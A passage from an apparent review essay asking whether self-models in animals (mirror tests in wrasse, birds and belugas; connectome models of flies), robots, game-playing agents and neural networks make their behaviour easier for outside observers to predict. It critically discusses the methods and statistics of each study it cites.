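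The researchers also put marked fish in neighbouring tanks separated by glass. None of the six fish scraped its own throat after seeing a mark on its neighbour. This counts against the idea that seeing a parasite on any fish triggers scraping. But a neighbour, unlike a reflection, does not move in step with the fish watching it, so the result shows that synchrony matters but not how the fish interprets it.

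Across this and the earlier experiment, 17 of 18 wrasse passed the mirror test, compared with about 40 per cent of 97 chimpanzees. Wrasse have a strong reason to remove anything that looks like a parasite, whereas chimpanzees quickly lose interest in a spot of colour, so the higher pass rate does not mean that wrasse have more self-awareness.

### Passing without a self-concept, and failing with one

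The same experiments also provide the clearest evidence that an animal can fail the test for reasons unrelated to self-representation. Six of the 14 fish received blue, green and brown marks at different times. All six scraped at a brown mark, but none scraped at a blue or green one. If the researchers had used only blue and green marks, they would have recorded six failures by fish that could pass.

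De Waal gives other reasons why an animal might fail the mirror test. Some animals avoid looking at what they take to be a stranger, and others rely mainly on smell. Dogs spend longer sniffing their own urine when someone has added an unfamiliar odour to it. But low motivation cannot explain every failure. In *Carrion crows (Corvus corone corone) fail the mirror mark test yet again* (2020), the crows readily interacted with a mark they could see directly, but the mirror did not significantly increase their interest in a mark they could not see without it.

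Results in birds have been hard to reproduce. In 2008 Helmut Prior and colleagues reported in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* that two of five magpies passed the mirror-mark test. When other researchers repeated the experiment with more magpies, the birds directed more behaviour at their own bodies in front of cardboard than in front of the mirror. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014), in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, tried the magpie design on jackdaws and raised doubts about using stickers as marks. According to *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, three studies have claimed self-recognition in birds of the crow family, but later attempts to replicate such findings have failed and several other species have had negative results.

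The conclusion drawn from the latest wrasse experiment depends heavily on interpretation. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of nine fish marked before they had ever seen a mirror scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one. The researchers argue that the fish could not have learned to recognise themselves so fast without an existing sense of self.

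The 2022 study included a very similar test, in which five of nine fish without mirror experience scraped their throats. Gallup and a colleague had proposed that such fish should not pass, because an animal needs time to discover whose reflection it is seeing. Kohda and colleagues therefore expected sceptics to use this result against them. In 2025, largely the same researchers presented the same kind of result as evidence in their favour.

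The fish's fast success is ambiguous because they spent about 4 to 140 minutes checking the reflection's movements, which may be long enough to learn something. Sogawa also told reporters that the fish were probably aware of something unusual on their bodies before they saw the mirror. If so, they could feel the mark, which was de Waal's original objection.

Photographs provide better evidence that the fish learn something specific about their own appearance. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* reports that wrasse attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers. After living with a mirror and passing the mark test, they became much less aggressive towards their own photograph than towards a stranger's. A photograph doesn't move with the fish, so synchrony cannot explain the difference. Still, the fish may have learned only that this particular face is harmless.

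The most recent claim concerns beluga whales. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) analysed video of four captive whales from 2001. Two whales used the mirror for what the researchers classed as self-inspection, and one of these passed a single mark test out of a series. The mark was visible in some recordings, so the researchers could not always judge the whale's behaviour blind. The evidence is suggestive at best. *Simian Selves* (2026), a history of the mirror test, records that half a century after his first experiment Gallup still accepted self-recognition only in great apes, specifically chimpanzees and orangutans.

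*On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) defends the test by arguing that animals that pass do so smoothly, without reward or trial and error. This is a good argument against simple conditioning, but it doesn't settle how much an animal must represent about itself to pass. An animal might only need to link a moving image to its own body, without any beliefs about its character, history or future choices.

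De Waal thinks that self-awareness comes in degrees, with no sharp line, and that every animal has some, since even a monkey that fails the mark test must know whether a branch will bear its weight. Capuchin monkeys don't recognise themselves in a mirror, but they don't treat their reflection as a stranger either. Females made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflection than with an unfamiliar monkey.

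De Waal's minimal "self-concept" is close to an implicit self-model as defined here, so his claim that every animal has one is easy to accept. His broader point is more useful for prediction than a list of species that pass the mirror test, because it focuses on what each animal can do with information about itself. A forecaster can predict that a wrasse with a brown mark on its throat will scrape its throat in front of a mirror without resolving the dispute. The dispute would matter in a new situation, such as one where the mirror image lags by a few seconds.

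### Predicting animals from what they did before

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, often divide it into discrete acts such as feeding, walking and grooming, and count how often each act follows another. The simplest model based on these counts is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next act depends only on the present one. If an animal grooms after 70 out of every 100 feeds, an observer who always predicts grooming after feeding will be right 70 per cent of the time. The observer doesn't need access to the animal's brain or have to assume that the animal represents itself.

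Its main weakness is that the present act may leave out a longer-lasting state, such as hunger. Suppose hungry flies try to feed on 90 per cent of their contacts with sugar, full flies try on 10 per cent, and half the flies are hungry. An observer who sees only that a fly has touched sugar can predict whether it will try to feed with at most 50 per cent accuracy. Being able to tell from the fly's recent meals whether it is hungry raises that to 90 per cent.

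In the nine marked wrasse that Sogawa and colleagues watched, the order of behaviours was easy to predict, but the timing was not. Aggression, where it occurred, always came before the stage of checking the reflection's movements, and scraping came only after that stage had ended. Aggression lasted anywhere from 31 seconds to 31 minutes, and three of the fish did not scrape their throats within the two hours.

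### Predicting a fly from its wiring

A forecaster can also start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections (synapses) between them. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used the connectome of an adult fruit fly to simulate about 127,000 neurons. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) had simulated about 20,000 neurons, and only in a resting state.

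Each simulated neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. When it fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction of the change depends on the chemical the neuron releases, which another program had predicted from microscope images. The researchers took nearly all the settings from earlier work and adjusted only one, the strength of a single synapse. They did not train the model to reproduce any behaviour.

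The researchers switched on a few neurons in the model and checked which others became active. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. To check that this depended on the real wiring, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The motor neuron then responded strongly in only 1 of 100 simulations, but it had done so in every simulation with the correct wiring.

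The researchers' largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of the brain. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would lift the proboscis, and the researchers then used light to activate the same neurons in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would produce a response, and 10 did. It predicted no response from the other 95, but 4 did produce one.

The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. This slightly overstates its skill, because most of these neurons do not affect the proboscis. Predicting "no response" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent. The model identified 10 of the 14 types that do affect the proboscis.

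Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with the experiments. Without the large test, the figure was 84 per cent. Some of the successes were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When the researchers activated them in live flies, the flies responded less to dilute sugar but still extended the proboscis to concentrated sugar, as the model had predicted.

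The model also worked for grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings from live flies confirmed this. Someone who looked only at the direct connections might have expected both groups to activate it. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons reduced the second group's effect, though nobody had yet tested this in a fly. Sapkal and colleagues later activated the model's neurons for walking and for tasting sugar at the same time to identify neurons that regulate walking.

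The model missed one type of neuron that makes flies extend the proboscis, probably because every neuron in the simulation is silent until something activates it. Switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself therefore has no effect, whereas in a real brain it might quiet a neuron that was inhibiting a third. The model also leaves out hunger, thirst and the slower chemical signals that change how neurons respond. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, researchers have found that wiring alone predicts poorly how activity spreads, partly because of such signals.

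The 91 per cent figure is for predictions, mostly yes or no, of what happens when somebody activates or silences certain neurons. The model does not predict what a free fly will do over the next minute, which also depends on what the fly encounters and how hungry it is. But the researchers made the predictions they did make without finding, or looking for, any self-representation in the fly.

### People, and the flexibility confound

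People have far richer self-models than flies, but they are still hard to predict in detail. A close friend may know that someone will order coffee but not what they will say while drinking it. A person's self-model sometimes helps an observer. Someone's statement that they will catch the six o'clock train is probably a better guide to where they will be at half past six than a record of their movements last month. But the ability to think about their own plans also lets people change their minds, lie about the train, or hear a forecast and decide to prove it wrong.

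Comparing species cannot isolate how a self-model affects predictability, because animals with richer self-representation also tend to have more flexible behaviour. Apes and humans have larger brains than flies, learn for longer, and have many more options at any moment. Any of these differences could make them harder to predict, even if their self-models did not.

Which of two animals is more predictable can even depend on the measure used. Suppose an observer correctly predicts 80 per cent of the choices of an animal with two equally common options, and 50 per cent of the choices of an animal with eight. The first animal looks more predictable, but guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time for the first and 12.5 per cent for the second. The observer has therefore improved on chance by a factor of 1.6 for the first animal and 4 for the second. The figures for flies are even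 harder to compare with human ones, because nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain from which to make the same kind of forecast.

Self-recognition and flexibility may be less closely linked than they seem. Crows and parrots behave flexibly but mostly fail the mark test, while nearly all the wrasse pass it. If both results reflected what these animals represent about themselves, comparing how well observers can predict the animals' behaviour would help to separate the effects of self-recognition and flexibility. Disputes over the test make such a comparison hard to rely on.

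Comparing an animal with itself avoids much of the problem. A wrasse has about the same range of behaviour before and after it has lived with a mirror, but afterwards it is less aggressive towards its own photograph. Anyone predicting its reaction to the photograph therefore needs to know whether it has learned its own face. This shows that self-recognition can change what an animal does, but not that it makes the animal easier or harder to predict.

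The fly with the rotated head is better evidence on this question, at least for the simplest kind of self-model. Its efference copy is intact but now gives the wrong prediction. The fly can no longer steer, but its behaviour in the light has become very easy to predict because it circles. An accurate efference copy had helped the fly act well without making it easier for an observer to predict. Biologists can seldom change an animal's self-model without disturbing much else, but engineers can build two robots that differ in little except whether they have one.

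## How robots and learned agents come to represent themselves

Engineers can give a self-model to only one of two otherwise similar machines and compare them. They usually compare performance, but some of the results also bear on how well an observer could predict a machine's behavior.

### Finding oneself on a screen

In most video games, a learned agent never has to work out which figure it controls. If it always controls the green paddle on the right, training can build that fact into the policy. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), by De Freitas and colleagues, describes simple games in which several candidates appear on the screen and players have to find out which one they control before they can play effectively. The paper uses a demanding notion of self, a representation of one's body at a particular time and place that also identifies this body as the agent.

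The 124 people who played were nearly optimal at finding themselves. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, although they can master much more complex games. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that being able to find themselves helps people cope with new settings.

In a made-up example of such a game, four identical figures stand on a board. The player's figure always moves in the direction of the arrow key pressed, and each of the others moves in one of the four directions at random. After one key press, the chance that all three others have moved differently from the player's figure is (3/4)³, or 42 per cent. The chance that each has done so at least once rises to 82 per cent after two presses and 95 per cent after three. The problem is easy, but the player has to remember which figures have matched every key press so far. Nayebi's result on memory therefore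 implies that an agent that plays such a game well must track in memory which figure is its own, though not necessarily in a form that anyone can read.

If that memory were readable, an observer could use it to interpret and predict the agent's actions. Suppose an agent controls the figure to the left of a treat but mistakes itself for the one on the right. It presses "left" to reach the treat, and the figure it actually controls moves away. An observer who doesn't know about the mistake may conclude that the agent dislikes treats, while one who can read "I am the figure on the right" in its memory can predict the next key press.

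### Giving an agent a way to find itself

Standard agents can also fail when only the layout of a familiar game changes. In *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024) trained a Deep Q-Network (DQN), an influential 2015 algorithm that learns from screen images, on a version of Space Invaders. The DQN averaged 510 points out of a possible 1,000. When they partly randomised the enemies' positions, it scored 280, about the same as random play.

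They compared it with an agent that uses hand-written rules to find itself. The agent first looks for an object with a unique appearance, then for one that is always on the screen. If several candidates remain, it presses keys to see which one consistently responds. It then sorts the other objects into categories, such as harmful moving objects, and learns how to deal with each category.

This agent scored all 1,000 points in the standard game, and still did when Jaiswal and Srivastava changed the colours, sizes or images of the objects, while DQN dropped to about 300. But when they moved the enemies, the agent's score fell to 420, so knowing which object it controlled was not enough to handle a new layout. Its other successes may have come more from the categories than from its search for the object it controlled. It also started with a list of objects, which DQN did not have.

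Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, replace such rules with a measurement. Their agent plays the Atari games Pong and Breakout from a list of numbers that describes the state of the game. It has no neural network and learns by counting which events follow which. Nobody tells it which of the numbers is the position of its own paddle. It takes the tenth of the numbers that change most actively as candidates and calculates for each

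log₂ [ P(next value | last value, last action) / P(next value | last value) ]

The result, in bits, is how much more predictable a number becomes when the agent takes its last action into account. If the average over several thousand steps is at least 1 bit, meaning that knowing the action roughly doubles the probability assigned to the value that occurs, the agent treats the number as part of itself. Otherwise it discards the number.

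Suppose the agent moves its paddle left, moves it right or leaves it still equally often. Without knowledge of the action, each of the three next positions has a probability of 1/3. If knowing the action raises the probability of the correct position to 0.9, the gain is log₂ 2.7, or about 1.4 bits, and the paddle passes the test. The gain for the opponent's paddle is almost zero. The threshold suits this game better than some others, because an agent with only two equally frequent actions could gain at most 1 bit, and only if its controls never failed. The method identifies whatever the agent controls, which may be more than its body, so an opponent that copied the agent's every move would also pass.

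Once the agent has found its paddle, it picks the most desirable next game state, looks up where its paddle is in that state, and chooses the action that most often moves the paddle there. Pivovarov and Shumsky say that this improves its play and makes its decisions far more transparent than those of their earlier agent, which had no such self-model. A developer who can read the paddle's current and intended positions should be able to predict many of its moves. But part of that advantage comes from reading the intended position, and researchers have read similar intentions from DRC, which plays Sokoban and has no built-in self-model.

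### Using an action without recording it

The calculation in MARTI-5 is similar to the agency gain that Ye measured in a neural network. MARTI-5 stores the result as an explicit label on one of its inputs. Ye asked whether a network trained to predict would develop something similar on its own, and found that the network could make good use of its action without keeping a readable record of having acted.

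The network has 192 units and a memory that never resets. It predicts four noisy, wave-like signals, and its action adds to one of them. In the version without a record of past actions, a predictor that was given the current action had 81 per cent lower error than one that was not. When Ye replaced the real action with a zero, the first predictor's error rose more than twentyfold.

In a related experiment, the network acted in bursts separated by quiet periods. Ye trained it to distinguish three states in its memory: acting now, recently acted (stopped within the last 50 steps), and inactive for longer. A linear probe identified only 12.3 per cent of the "recently acted" steps. Making the actions stronger raised this by just 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex probe did worse.

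Ye then gave the network one extra input, a running average of the size of its recent actions, and the probe's success rose to 56.5 per cent. This input nearly supplies the answer, since about 8 per cent of its strength remains 50 steps after the last action. It did not make the action more useful for prediction. The predictor that knew the action had 80.7 per cent less error than the one that did not, almost the same reduction as before.

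The missing record is less surprising given that an action in this experiment affects the signal immediately, so the network gains little by remembering for 50 steps that it has acted. This fits Nayebi's principle that tasks can only require the distinctions they test. The comparison between the benefit of knowing the action and the record of it is also indirect, because Ye used a different version of the network for each. Ye measured the benefit in a version with fixed recurrent weights, whose predictor received the action as a direct input, but looked for a record of the action in a version whose recurrent weights had been trained to store one.

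Ye also tested how long an encoding lasts when nothing forces the network to keep it, using the easier question of whether the network was acting at that moment. Ye trained two networks to encode the answer. The first network's actions depended on its own memory, while the second's were random noise with matching statistics. After training, accuracy was 95.3 per cent in the first network and 91.9 per cent in the second. Ye then removed the training signal, froze all the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9 per cent in the first network but had fallen to 53.9 per cent, close to guessing, in the second.

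Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only when it is causally useful for prediction. The result fits that conclusion but does not establish it. No weights changed during the 5,000 steps, so the experiment shows how well the running memory retained the information, not which encodings further training would preserve or erase.

In a side result, Ye trained the network's choice of actions to maximise agency gain, and the network settled on an almost constant action. Agency gain disappeared, because a predictor that isn't told the action can learn to allow for one that barely changes. Knowing its own action no longer helped the network, but its behaviour had become easier to predict, since anyone could guess its next action by repeating its last one.

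These results come from one researcher's preprint about a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters in an artificial world. Most of the figures come from a single training run, and Ye corrected errors in part of an earlier version. Attempts to extend the method to movement on a two-dimensional grid failed. The percentages are therefore little evidence about game-playing agents or robots. The experiments do support the narrower point that a failed search for a readable self-variable does not show that an agent ignores its own actions. If an agent has a separate predictor, a developer who probes the agent for "I am acting" and finds nothing should also give the predictor a false action and check whether its predictions get worse.

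### Robots that learn their own bodies

Robots have more obvious reasons to model themselves, because they can break and practice with a real body is slow. In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson described a four-legged robot that built a physical model of its own body and used it to work out how to walk. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the robot relied on a built-in simulator, so it did not also have to learn the laws of mechanics. The paper cites this work among the studies in which self-models helped robots recover from damage such as the loss of a leg.

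A self-model could help a robot adapt to damage. When a robot learns a policy by trial and error, all of the policy's responses depend on the shape of the robot's body, so a robot that loses part of a leg may have to relearn most of them. If it has a separate model of its body, it can shorten one leg in the model until the predictions match its sensor readings again, and then try out new gaits in the model without falling over.

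After such a recovery, records of the robot's old gait are of little use to an observer, but the revised model, if the observer can read it, shows which leg the robot now treats as short. The 2006 experiment, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it, was about what the robot gained, not how well anyone could predict its behavior.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to measure when a self-model is useful. They used six simulated robots, ranging from simple machines to a humanoid, and counted each robot's degrees of freedom, the number of ways its joints can move. Each robot first moved at random. A network used the data from these movements to learn to predict the robot's next joint positions, speeds and tilt, given its current state and motor commands. A policy then learned to walk by practising in this model. For comparison, another policy learned from the same amount of data without a model.

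With 1,000 recorded states, the advantage of the self-model grew with the number of degrees of freedom, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between robots (R² = 0.90), though this figure comes from only six robots. The researchers also tested a real four-legged robot with 12 degrees of freedom and 6,000 recorded states, and reported a 3,000 per cent improvement. That percentage is hard to interpret because the robot without a self-model never walked. If it had moved forward 10 centimetres, covering 3.1 metres with a self-model would count as a 3,000 per cent improvement.

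The self-model also made it easier to learn a second skill. After a simulated robot had learned to walk, the researchers used the same self-model to train it to jump, without collecting new data. They had to supply a new reward, because the model predicts only how the body moves.

The robot's self-model is in effect a world model that covers only the body, so it is a poor guide to what the robot will do. The same model served for both walking and jumping, and an observer who has the model but not the policy cannot tell which to expect.

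The robot does not need its self-model to act. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the self-model to train a policy, a small network with two layers of 64 units, and then put the policy on the robot. The self-model is a learned simulator of the robot's body, so the developers could still run the policy in it to forecast the robot's movements. The simulated gaits suggest that this might work, since policies trained in the self-model walked much like those trained in the full simulator. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared how well the robots performed, and did not test whether the self-model helped anyone predict their movements.

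### Which body is mine

A robot that learns about its body through a camera must also work out which body is its own when someone else is in view. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, cite several studies from 2022 to 2025 in which robots learned visual self-models with no other agent present. The team wanted a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom to learn one with other agents present, without a description of its body or labels showing which body was its own.

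When the robot's joint sensors show that its left arm is up, one of the silhouettes in the current camera image should have its left arm up, while the silhouettes in an image from another moment probably won't match. The method uses two networks to convert the joint readings and each silhouette into lists of numbers. Training makes the list for the joint readings more similar to the list for at least one silhouette from the same moment than to the lists for silhouettes from other moments. The other body's movements have no consistent relation to the joint readings, so the networks learn to pick out the robot's own silhouette.

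On new images, the system chose the right body 99.7 per cent of the time when the other body was a human, and 99.5 per cent in a simulation with two identical robots. The second result is more convincing because the system could not tell the robots apart by appearance. Chen and colleagues also gave the joint angles and images to general-purpose models that can interpret pictures. In the test with two robots, GPT-5.5 was right 62 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The trained system still needs the other body to move differently. Like the cleaner wrasse that watched their neighbours through glass, it can use synchrony as a cue, but a second robot that copied every pose would remove that cue.

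The system then used the silhouettes it had chosen to learn a self-model that predicts, for any set of joint angles, which points in space the robot's body will fill. This self-model was as accurate as one trained on perfect labels: the predicted and actual body overlapped by 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers swapped some of the labels, the overlap fell to 0.87 when 90 per cent of the labels were correct, 0.72 when 70 per cent were correct and 0.11 when half were correct.

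When the labels were slightly corrupted, the model kept the main shape of the robot but added a faint "ghost" body where the other agent stood. Because the self-model is explicit, developers can display it, notice that it includes the other agent in the robot's body, and correct the fault before the robot moves.

The real robot used its self-model to move its hand to a small lamp, and came within the required 100 millimetres in 44 of 50 attempts. When the lamp was behind a board with a round hole, the robot found a successful path for its arm in 10 of 14 arrangements. It could also copy human poses with an average error of 36 millimetres, but it needed external support because the model represents the body's shape and not its balance.

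These figures measure how well the robot carries out tasks, not how well a bystander could predict its movements. The self-model might help with prediction too, since a developer who knows the joint angles the robot is about to adopt can use it to check whether the arm will hit anyone. But the self-model does not determine which angles the robot will choose. In the board task, the robot found its path with a planner that searches partly at random, so someone who knew the target and had the same self-model might predict where the hand would end up but not how it would get there.

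### Agents in front of a mirror

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents without special training could find out about their own bodies. Each agent was a vision-language model (a model that takes in images as well as text) controlling a body in a simulated room. It saw the room from its own viewpoint and had to go to the cube whose colour matched its body. It could see its body's colour only in a mirror, which was not labelled or described as one.

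In other conditions, the researchers removed the mirror, gave the agent a false written statement about its colour, or added up to six other agents. In the final condition, objects partly hid the reflection and the agent only had to name its colour. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for six of the eight models.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other agents | Partly hidden |
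|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
| Gemma4 31B | 57 | 5 | 33 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly did best with the mirror, but it also chose correctly in about half the runs without one, which Ziliotto and colleagues attribute to shortcuts or guessing. The difference between the two conditions is a better measure of what the mirror contributed. It is 39 percentage points for Claude, 57 for Qwen and only 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini nevertheless did best when other agents were present. This may be partly because another agent could be the same colour as the model's own body, so the model could mistake that agent for itself and still pick the right cube. The reported margins of error imply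 only about 21 runs per model in each condition, so small differences could be due to chance.

The models rarely failed because they hadn't seen the mirror. Ministral had the mirror in view in 86 per cent of its runs in the basic condition but succeeded in only 10 per cent. Claude saw the mirror in every run that included a false statement about its body, but succeeded in only 14 per cent. A developer who knew how well Claude did in the basic condition would not have expected one false sentence to lower its success rate so much.

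The agents' statements about themselves were also a poor guide to what they did. Without a mirror, Claude named a colour for its body in every run, although it could not see its body. With the mirror and a false statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 95 per cent of runs but chose the matching cube in only 33 per cent. In roughly two-thirds of the runs in which it named the right colour, an observer who used that statement to predict its choice would have been wrong. The measure counts a correct statement even if the agent later changed its answer, so its last statement before choosing might have been a better predictor.

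## Whether training a network to model itself makes it easier to predict

In the experiments so far, a self-model could help an outside observer only if the observer could read it. But learning to model itself might also make a network simpler and more regular, and so easier to predict even for someone who never sees the self-model. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) proposed this idea and tested part of it in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*.

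### Two ways to lower the error

Premakumar and colleagues trained networks to classify images or texts, and added extra outputs that had to predict the activations in one or more of the network's own layers. Training minimised a combined loss:

loss = *w*₁ × classification loss + *w*₂ × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each task counts. In most training of this kind the right answers are fixed. For example, the correct label for a picture of a cat is "cat" whatever the network does. Here the right answers are the network's own activations, which training also changes. The network can therefore lower the second part of the loss either by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict.

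Suppose a neuron's activation is 4, and the network predicts it by multiplying it by 0.5, which gives 2. The squared error is (4 − 2)² = 4. If training raises the multiplier to 0.75, the prediction becomes 3 and the error falls to 1. If training instead halves the activation to 2, the prediction becomes 1 and the error also falls to 1, although the prediction is still only half the activation.

A network might also become easier to predict in less trivial ways, for example by ignoring input details it does not need for classification. Premakumar and colleagues expected self-modelling to simplify networks for this general reason.

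### Simpler networks with the same accuracy

They tested this on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, using a different type of network for each. They trained every version ten times. Before measuring a network's complexity, they removed its self-modelling outputs so that all the networks they compared had the same structure.

One measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. An input has little effect on the layer's output when its weight is close to zero, so a narrow spread around zero suggests that fewer weights have a large effect.

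The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which is roughly a network's effective number of parameters. Imagine all the settings of a two-weight network whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best. If both weights matter, these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If only one matters, they form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, which is much larger when ε is small. The RLCT is the exponent of ε, so it is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A low RLCT means many nearby settings do about equally well, so the network does not depend on the exact values of all its weights.

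Self-modelling reduced both the RLCT and the spread of the final weights in all three tasks. Giving self-modelling more weight generally lowered the RLCT further. It also narrowed the spread further for film reviews and, in most cases, for digits, but not consistently for photographs.

Accuracy on digits was mostly close to 100 per cent with or without self-modelling, and self-modelling slightly improved accuracy on film reviews. But the two smallest digit networks, with 64 and 128 neurons in the layer they had to predict, failed to learn the digits properly when self-modelling had a weight of 20 or 50. The RLCT values for those runs are not meaningful, because the calculation is valid only if training has settled at a minimum of the loss.

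Even for the other networks, the RLCT is only an estimate. Premakumar and colleagues obtained it by sampling weights near the trained ones, and they chose the sampling parameters partly by inspecting the resulting curves. A diagnostic that they expected to be close to 1 was relatively low. The consistent ordering of the networks is therefore more convincing than the exact values.

### From simplicity to prediction by outsiders

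Premakumar and colleagues argue that networks that model themselves should also be easier for other agents to model, and should therefore cooperate better. They compare this to lions that must anticipate each other's moves when they hunt together. In a short summary of their work, they state as a finding that self-modelling makes networks easier to predict.

The study did not test this, because nobody tried to predict the networks from outside. The networks also weren't agents, since a classifier's answer does not affect what it sees next. In the digit task, anyone who can read a digit can predict the answer of a network that is nearly always right, and self-modelling left the accuracy of most networks almost unchanged. Self-modelling could therefore have helped an outsider only by making it easier to predict which digits a network would get wrong.

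A simple agent can also be hard to predict, like the coin-flipping agent in the corridor. For a deterministic network, a simpler function is probably easier to learn from examples, so the hypothesis is plausible. But the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to large.

### Whether ordinary regularisation would do the same

Regularisation techniques discourage a network from becoming needlessly complex. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. If such a penalty produced the same simplification as self-modelling, then self-modelling would be a complicated way to get a result that existing techniques already achieve.

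The researchers' blog post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, argues that self-modelling differs from weight decay because its effect depends on the data, while weight decay shrinks weights regardless of the data. A commenter objected that the fairer comparison was with activation regularisation, which penalises large activations and so also depends on the data. A network could always predict that its activations are zero, and training could then shrink the activations to match. This would look like successful self-modelling, but the network would have no model of itself.

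The researchers accepted that the two methods were similar and said they would compare them experimentally. They argued that self-modelling is still more complex because the pressure on the activations depends on how good the predictions are, and both change during training.

Their formula for this also shows how little a self-model may involve. In the digit network, the output layer receives the very activations that it has to predict. If *a* is the list of activations and *W* is the matrix of weights that turns them into predictions, then, leaving aside a constant term, the error is

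*Wa* − *a* = (*W* − *I*)*a*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The network could make this error zero by copying each activation to the corresponding output. The researchers report that *W* moved towards *I* but did not reach it. To the extent that it did, the self-model was a copy of the network's present state. A copy contains no forecast of what the network will do next or in another situation, which is what an outsider would want to know.

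But shrinking activations cannot be the whole explanation. If all the activations in the last hidden layer halved, the weights that turn them into class scores would have to double to keep the scores the same. That would widen the spread of the final weights, but the researchers found that it narrowed. The networks must have either become less confident or changed in some other way. For photographs, the effect persisted when the researchers trained on randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored images, and training on such images is itself a form of regularisation.

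Another commenter suggested that the networks were too large for their tasks. Even the smallest one could classify digits almost perfectly, so self-modelling may have used up spare capacity that would otherwise have gone into memorising irrelevant details. The small networks' failure at high weights fits this explanation. If it is right, a network that needs all its capacity for a hard task could not model itself in such detail without doing the task worse. The commenter proposed easier targets, such as the average activation of a layer.

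The same commenter pointed out that the paper does not seem to report how accurately the networks predicted their own activations. This accuracy is the first thing to check when testing the hypothesis that networks make themselves easier to predict. Squared error alone would not be enough, since it falls when activations shrink. Dividing it by the variance of the activations would correct for this.

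### Judging another network's attention

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, came closer to testing what outsiders gain. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist who worked on both studies, is known for the attention schema theory. According to this theory, the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, much as it has a model of the body, and uses it to control its attention and to work out what other people are attending to. People mostly react to things they are paying attention to, so knowing what someone is attending to makes it easier to predict what they will do.

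Farrell and colleagues trained networks to distinguish between two kinds of picture, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. The networks used attention, a set of scores that determine how strongly each part of an image affects the processing of the others. Some of the networks also had an attention schema, a component that learned to predict the network's own final attention scores. This prediction counted for 5 per cent of the training loss and classification for 95 per cent.

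The researchers then used some networks as "senders" and others as "receivers". They recorded a sender's attention scores while it classified pictures, and made a scrambled copy of each record. A receiver had to tell the real records from the scrambled ones. It had already learned a different picture task, and the researchers retrained only its final part on 1,314 labelled records, then tested it on another 146. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over 27 measurements for each combination. Guessing would score 50.

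| | Receiver without schema | Receiver with schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender without schema | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| Sender with schema | 70.6 | 80.9 |

Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the receiver had none and by 26 points when the receiver had one. Giving the receiver a schema raised accuracy by only 2 points when the sender had none and by 10 points when the sender had one. In this experiment, self-modelling did more to make a network's attention recognisable to other networks than to help it recognise theirs.

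It is less clear that self-prediction caused the difference. The attention schema component predicted attention, but it also set some of the attention scores to zero. For senders with a schema, the researchers recorded the scores after this step, which ordinary senders did not have. If the zeros tend to fall in regular places, scrambling moves them to irregular ones, and a receiver could detect this even if the sender's attention had not become simpler in any other way. A good control would be a sender that can set its attention scores to zero in the same way but has never learned to predict them.

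Recognising a scrambled record is also much easier than forecasting. Someone who knows a little of a language can often tell that a sentence's words are out of order without being able to predict the next sentence. The receivers did not have to identify which picture the sender was given, or predict how the sender would classify it or where its attention would go next.

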